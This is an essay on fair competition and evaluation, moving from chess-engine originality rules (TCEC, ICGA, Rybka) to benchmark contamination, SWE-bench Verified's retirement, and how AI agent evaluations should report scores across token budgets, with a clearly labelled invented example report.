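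TCEC's tournament director made the rules after a committee discussed or voted on them. The committee considered an exception for programs derived from Leela, based on a precedent from the previous season, but the proposal failed. Deus X, Albert Silver's network running on Leela's engine, did not take part. Silver confirmed that it wouldn't meet the rule, so TCEC didn't have to investigate or penalize him afterwards.

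In 2019, a Leela developer who posts as crem tried to have the rule changed (*My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules*, 2019). He objected to an entry that combined an engine called Allie with a network called Stein. Allie had its own search but used Leela's backend, the code that defines the network's structure and runs it efficiently on the hardware. He estimated that about 90% of the code changes that had strengthened Leela over the previous year were in this backend. Allie received those improvements with no extra work, so he felt that Leela's developers were competing with themselves.

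Dietrich Kappe replied that researchers generally treat networks trained differently as different models, even if they have the same architecture (arrangement of layers). If sharing an architecture made an entry a copy, Leela itself would have to give up its place to AlphaZero. crem accepted that Leela's network was not fully original by that standard, and said TCEC's rules probably could not define where to draw the line.

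The best answer depends on what the contest is for. TCEC's stated aim was to find and rank the best chess software. A match between Leela and an engine with the same backend serves that aim, because it gives a fairly direct comparison of the rest of the two programs. But if a contest is meant to reward programmers' work, it is unfair to give Allie's author full credit for an engine that depends so heavily on Leela.

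### Strict rules or an organiser's discretion

crem had first suggested that TCEC simply admit engines at its own discretion. By his account, the director replied that the rules had to be strict, unambiguous and cover every case without human interpretation. But counting the unique parts still required interpretation, because someone had to decide whether the backend belonged to the network, the engine or neither.

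Discretion lets an organiser handle unforeseen cases, but entrants may not trust whoever exercises it. Another poster, Ovyron, suspected that TCEC's committee might be just one person, since he knew of no page that listed its members. He offered no evidence, but TCEC could have answered him by publishing the members' names.

TCEC's published rules later gave the organisers more discretion. Birchfield's *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training* quotes the full Season 20 rules, which don't mention uniqueness and leave the organisers to invite engines to the qualifying league. An engine's author could therefore spend months on a program without knowing whether TCEC would consider it original enough.

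When the ICGA rewrote Rule 2 in 2013, it combined a fixed requirement with the tournament director's judgment. Developers had to declare code and data from other sources, and the director could decide whether an undeclared derivative was close enough to amount to unfair competition. Entrants also had to keep their source code for at least a year after the event.

The ICGA also moved disputes to before the tournament. For the August 2013 championship, it promised to send applicants the list of entries right after April 1. Applicants had until April 15 to object to a rival, with reasons or evidence, and the ICGA would announce the accepted programs by April 30. This let the ICGA refuse to invite a copied program instead of stripping its author of a title years later, though it would not catch every copy.

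Early decisions also avoid the need to correct old results. In 2011, the ICGA moved every other program up one place and still counted their games against Rybka. This correction affected some titles more than others. In 2009, three programs had tied for second behind Rybka, which had dropped only one point in nine games. If any of the three took half a point from Rybka, leaving out the Rybka games would have broken the tie for the title.

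The correction also moved Loop to second place for 2007, although some people suspected that Loop was not original either. A critic in the TalkChess thread about FIDE's ruling called this a further mockery. Someone on the panel's side replied that the investigation of Loop had ended conclusively, but that Levy had been unable to contact its author. Correcting one entrant's record while leaving a similar case unresolved made the ICGA look selective, even if its decision on Rybka was right.

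Reversing a decision can help an organiser's reputation, as when the ICGA consulted competitors and dropped its eight-core rule. Rajlich had no comparable way to challenge his disqualification. A lawyer who posts as syzygy criticised FIDE for refusing to review how the ICGA had applied its rules. He also pointed out that a cyclist accused of doping can take the whole case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

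### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

An AI benchmark can also become invalid after developers publish years of results on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, had lost its value. Some of its problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had released the benchmark in 2024, after programmers screened an older set of problems for such faults.

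The two problems push scores in opposite directions and can hide each other. Suppose a model can solve 70 out of 100 tasks. Faulty tests reject ten of its correct solutions, but it passes ten tasks it can't solve because it saw the published answers in training. It still scores 70%, so neither problem is visible in the score. If the next model has seen more of the answers, it may score higher even if it is no better at programming.

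Faulty tests can also help reveal that a model has seen the answers. If ten of the 100 tests accept only the original programmer's version of a fix, a model that works out the fixes itself will rarely score much above 90%. A score of 97% would be suspicious, but it would not prove that the model had memorised answers, because the model might have guessed which version the tests accept.

FIDE's Ethics Commission took a similar view of statistics in its June 2014 report. An anti-cheating committee had suggested that statistical evidence could sometimes be enough to convict a player. The commission disagreed, saying statistics should mainly guide investigations and a conviction needed other evidence. For a benchmark, the other evidence could be answers found in the training data, or a model reproducing an obscure detail of a published fix that it could not have inferred from the problem.

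OpenAI had a stake in the decision, because it had released the benchmark and competed on it. A company whose rivals are catching up on a benchmark may be glad to see it retired. But the decision was in one respect easier to accept than the one against Rybka, because it did not accuse a particular competitor or transfer a title. Outsiders can also check the claim about faulty tests by running correct solutions through them. Checking what models saw in training is much harder, since companies rarely let anyone search their training data.

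Evaluators can correct some old scores. If they kept each model's solutions, they can repair the tests and rerun them on those solutions, which is one reason to copy the ICGA's rule about keeping source code. But rescoring can't remove the effect of answers a model has already seen. To do that, evaluators need new problems and access to the old models, and even then they would be measuring performance on a different test.

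### When the developer runs the test

A company that tests its own model often chooses the tasks, sets up the model, pays for the computation and decides which results to publish. The ICGA's critics complained that rivals had judged Rajlich, but a company in this position judges itself. Van den Herik and colleagues cite the legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause.

A company can pay for a test without controlling the result. The evaluator should choose the tasks and settings before seeing any results, and should be free to publish the results without the company's approval. TCEC comes close to this, because it runs every engine itself and broadcasts the games. Testing models on hidden tasks, as ARC Prize does, also helps, but the dispute over its two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that even an independent evaluator has to make choices about the set-up that others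 can contest.

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private, as did chess programmers, especially those who sold their engines. The 14 programmers who complained about Rybka proposed that every entrant deposit a copy of the exact program it played with. If a justified suspicion arose, a small impartial group would examine the source code in confidence. An AI company could similarly preserve the tested version of its model and the full records of its runs, and let an outside examiner search the training data for test answers.

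An outside body with limited access could still rule on procedure. FIDE's commission could decide whether the ICGA had a proper basis for its penalty without deciding whether Rybka was a copy. Likewise, an examiner who cannot afford to repeat a company's most expensive test could check whether the company followed its published plan, reported all its runs and disclosed any changes. This would leave some doubt about the score but make selective reporting much harder.

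The examiner also needs a way to respond if a company refuses to cooperate. Outside evaluators often depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and may lose it if they publish an unwelcome result. The 2003 decision on List suggests a modest remedy. The organisers excluded the program because its author refused an inspection, and they did not have to prove that anything had been copied. An evaluator could similarly decline to verify a score when the company withholds the records behind it, without accusing anyone of cheating.

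## What a full report would cost and contain

The main practical objection to capability curves is their cost. The comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covered nine models and nine benchmarks, and its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reported a total of about $46,000 after the leaderboard had grown.

The average attempt cost less than $2, but some benchmarks were far more expensive. One pass through GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with web search and other tools, cost up to $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The same article describes a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic, which found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

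More expensive runs didn't reliably score higher. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. In most of the leaderboard's comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy.

These figures mostly cover one attempt per task, which is weak evidence of reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% if it has to succeed in all eight runs. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

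### Why large budgets become unaffordable

The most an evaluation can cost is

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

for each model and scaffold. AISI's full cyber evaluation used 107 tasks, five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens, according to Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. That allows 26.75 billion tokens per model. AISI's most expensive attempts at this limit cost a little under $60, so the total could reach about $32,000.

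The same design could cost $642,000 with a budget of a billion tokens, the amount one model used on MirrorCode, and $5.35 billion with the $10 million per task that Brown thinks a state could spend. Actual bills would be lower because many attempts end early, but no evaluator could afford the larger budget.

Almost all of this expense comes from runs at the largest token budget. An evaluator who has paid for runs at 50 million tokens can estimate scores at 1 million and 10 million from the same runs at almost no extra cost.

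Some testers told Axios that they were also getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### Stopping at a minimum informative budget

An evaluator could save money by stopping at AISI's proposed "minimum informative budget", which it could find, for example, by doubling the budget until the number of solved tasks stops rising.

Checking whether attempts run out of tokens isn't enough to tell whether a larger budget would help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

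The doubling method can also stop too early. Suppose one task in a test needs 30 million tokens and the rest need at most 5 million. Doubling the budget from 5 million to 10 million doesn't raise the score, so the evaluator stops before the model can complete the longest task. Including tasks of intermediate length would reduce this risk.

Small samples are another problem. In the FrontierMath test by McFadyen and colleagues, each model made 60 attempts in each feedback condition. A single success in the second half of the token budget would add 1.7 points, which corresponds to a slope of

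1.7 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 5.5 points per tenfold increase

That is well above their one-point threshold for a plateau, so one lucky attempt could decide whether the model appeared to have reached its limit.

### Fewer tasks or fewer repeats

An evaluator can also reserve the largest budgets for a few tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) gave each of four agents 100 million tokens per session and five sessions per task. This budget limited the study to 14 tasks, which still required about 28 billion tokens in total. A sample of 14 tasks can show whether agents keep improving, but it gives only a rough estimate of their performance on other work.

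Running only a selected set of tasks saves less computation with agents than with simple question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation for one question-and-answer test by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the ranking of models. For agents, keeping only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70% cut computation by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This method also removes the hardest tasks, which a safety assessor most needs to test with a large budget.

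Another option is to stop repeating a task once the result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that ends the trials when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It cut 57% to 97% of planned trials on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since one rare success may be the most important result.

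Those benchmarks included MATH and GPQA Diamond, where each trial is short and an evaluator can plan many repeats. An agent test with five attempts per task has fewer repeats to cut, and AISI expects smaller savings there. The tool also doesn't make each attempt cheaper.

### Projecting the effect of more attempts

The remaining option is to predict results at high compute from results at low compute. This is easiest to study for repeated, independent attempts, where the chance of at least one success depends only on the number of attempts and on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For hard tasks, p is difficult to estimate. Suppose a model fails all 16 attempts at a task. If p is 0.1%, this happens 98% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of success. But we can't tell from 16 failures whether p is 0.1% or zero, in which case no number of attempts would help.

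*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by assuming that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It also allocates more attempts to the hardest tasks. Its predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem than those of earlier methods.

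Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with results from 16 attempts per task. For Llama 3 70B, an older open model, on the mathematics problems in MATH, the range was 0.003% to 7.6%. The real figure was about 3.1%. More tasks would not narrow this range, but 64 attempts per task narrowed it to between 3.08% and 3.19%.

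Singh and Singh also tested beta-distribution forecasts based on 64 attempts. In three cases the predicted failure rate was 6% to 43% too high. In the fourth, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, it was about 200 times too low, because one very hard problem accounted for nearly all the failures. They recommend reporting measured results, the range consistent with the data, and model-based forecasts separately.

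These methods assume that each attempt starts afresh. They don't cover an agent that learns from its previous failures.

### Projecting longer runs

Less evidence supports projecting what one long attempt would achieve. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using statistical fits to 20 runs, all cut off at 1 million tokens, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a newer model would solve. A low-compute test may therefore show that a model is better than its predecessor but miss the new ability that matters most. AISI still lists prediction from runs that use less compute as an open question.

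A straight line through the early results can also be too optimistic. Liu and colleagues compared each agent's best solution so far at different budgets and converted the comparisons to Elo. As a reference, they worked out what an agent would gain simply by starting again many times and keeping the best result. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, the best of all n + m is equally likely to be any of them. The first side therefore wins with probability n / (n + m), an Elo advantage of

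400 × log₁₀(n/m)

so ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points. Several agents initially gained more than this from a longer session, but across all the tasks combined, all four were gaining less by the time they reached 100 million tokens. Extending their early gains in a straight line would have overestimated their later performance.

A larger budget could still have been useful. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than using one long session and 355 points higher than using ten short ones. A projection based on one long session could therefore understate what a user could achieve by dividing the budget better.

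Projections of chess strength were often too high for the same reason. Newborn's rule, for example, overestimated strength at deeper searches. If every doubling had helped Houdini as much as the first one measured, twelve doublings would have added more than 3,600 points instead of about 2,000.

More compute can make results worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimated redshifts, which astronomers use to measure distances to galaxies. Agents with no extra information about the task did worse on average with a long budget than with a short one, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. When they knew more about how their solution had to work, they did better with the long budget. Projecting from one setting to the other would therefore have wrongly predicted whether a longer budget helped.

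An evaluator who publishes a projection should therefore test it on results they already have. For example, they could use runs cut off at 5 million tokens to predict the score at 50 million, compare the prediction with the measured score, and publish the error.

### What the published recommendations ask for

Brown proposes that evaluators plot performance against compute, and that benchmarks and companies' preparedness frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. McFadyen and colleagues, writing for AISI, propose that evaluators report results over a range of budgets, document and justify their protocol, and compare models at matched budgets within a large shared range.

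| What to report or change | Brown | McFadyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at several budgets | Yes | Yes |
| Largest budget | High enough to reflect realistic use | Large, and the same for all models compared |
| Number of answers, feedback and division of the budget | Not included | Yes, with reasons |
| Whether gains come from new tasks, reliability or efficiency | Not included | Where possible |
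| Companies' safety frameworks | Yes | Not included |

The two sets are compatible, but McFadyen and colleagues give much more detail about what a report should contain. Brown's proposals go further on how companies should use the results. None of the six recommendations mentions the date of the prices or the staff time spent on elicitation, although both can change how readers interpret a score.

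A shared file format can make reports easier to compare and reuse. Every Eval Ever, from the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for evaluation data, tools for checking files against it, and converters for several popular testing systems, including AISI's Inspect. Hugging Face argues that publishing detailed results in this format would save money, because companies, academics and auditors now often pay to run the same tests. But a common format doesn't ensure that two evaluators used comparable budgets.

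### A worked report for an invented agent

The following report describes an invented agent, Agent C, and all its figures are invented. The third column marks the smallest set of fields needed for a fair comparison with another agent.

| Field | Agent C (invented) | Needed for a fair comparison? | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 unpublished software tasks, 10 minutes to 20 hours of human work | Yes | Both |
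| Score at 1 million tokens | 31% ± 11 | At least one shared budget | Buyer |
| Score at 10 million tokens | 46% ± 11 | At least one shared budget | Buyer |
| Score at 50 million tokens | 55% ± 11 | At least one shared budget | Safety assessor |
| Slope at the largest budget | 10 points per tenfold increase (5 to 19) | No | Safety assessor |
| Still rising? | Yes | No | Safety assessor |
| Unit | All tokens read and written, including cached text | Yes | Both |
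| Average cost per attempt at the three budgets | $0.90, $5.70 and $17.70, at prices on 1 December 2026 | Only if budgets are in dollars | Buyer |
| Scaffold | General command-line agent, version 2.1, told its budget | Yes | Both |
| Attempts | Five per task, one answer each, scores averaged | Yes | Both |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 43 of 60 (72%) | No | Safety assessor |
| Feedback | Agent's own tests only, not told if its answer is right | Yes | Both |
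| Elicitation | 12 configurations tried on 20 other tasks, 40 staff hours, no further training | Yes | Safety assessor |
| Projected score at 200 million tokens | 61%, not measured | No | Safety assessor |

The margins of 11 points are 95% intervals. They are wide because Agent C solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. If its success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 43 points, the margin is

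1.96 × 43 / √60 ≈ 11

Treating the 300 attempts as independent would give a misleadingly small margin of about 6 points, because five attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks.

Agent C scored 52% at 25 million tokens, so the slope over the last doubling is (55 − 52) / log₁₀ 2, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Only nine attempts first succeeded in that interval, and chance variation in that count gives the range of 5 to 19 points. The curve was almost certainly still rising.

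The projection to 200 million tokens assumes that the final slope continues for two more doublings. It may be too high, because extending the line from 1 million to 10 million tokens would have predicted 56.5% at 50 million, 1.5 points too high.

The main runs would cost 300 × $17.70, or $5,310. Another 300 attempts, limited to 1 million tokens each, would cost at most $300 at $1 per million tokens, and would show whether Agent C plans differently when told its budget is small. Most of the other fields only require the evaluator to write down what they did.

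Leaving out a required field can reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival's developer reports 65% on the same tasks at 50 million tokens per attempt, but doesn't mention that a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The rival appears to beat Agent C's 55%, but Agent C scores 72% under the same rule. Even the smallest set of required fields should also include elicitation, because the rival's developer might have tried hundreds of configurations on the test tasks.

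One shared budget is enough for a fair comparison at that budget, but not at others, where the order may change.

A buyer mainly needs to know the score at a price they can pay. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) distinguishes the money spent on comparing agents from the limit on running the chosen one, and a buyer should set each separately. Raising Agent C's limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens costs an extra $12 per task attempted, and the agent completes nine more tasks in every hundred. Each additional success therefore costs about $133, so the higher limit is worthwhile only if the buyer values a completed task at more than that.

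A safety assessor should start with the result at the largest budget and the slope. The slope shows that Agent C's 55% is only a lower bound. The 72% is more relevant than the 55% if an attacker could try five times and recognise a success.
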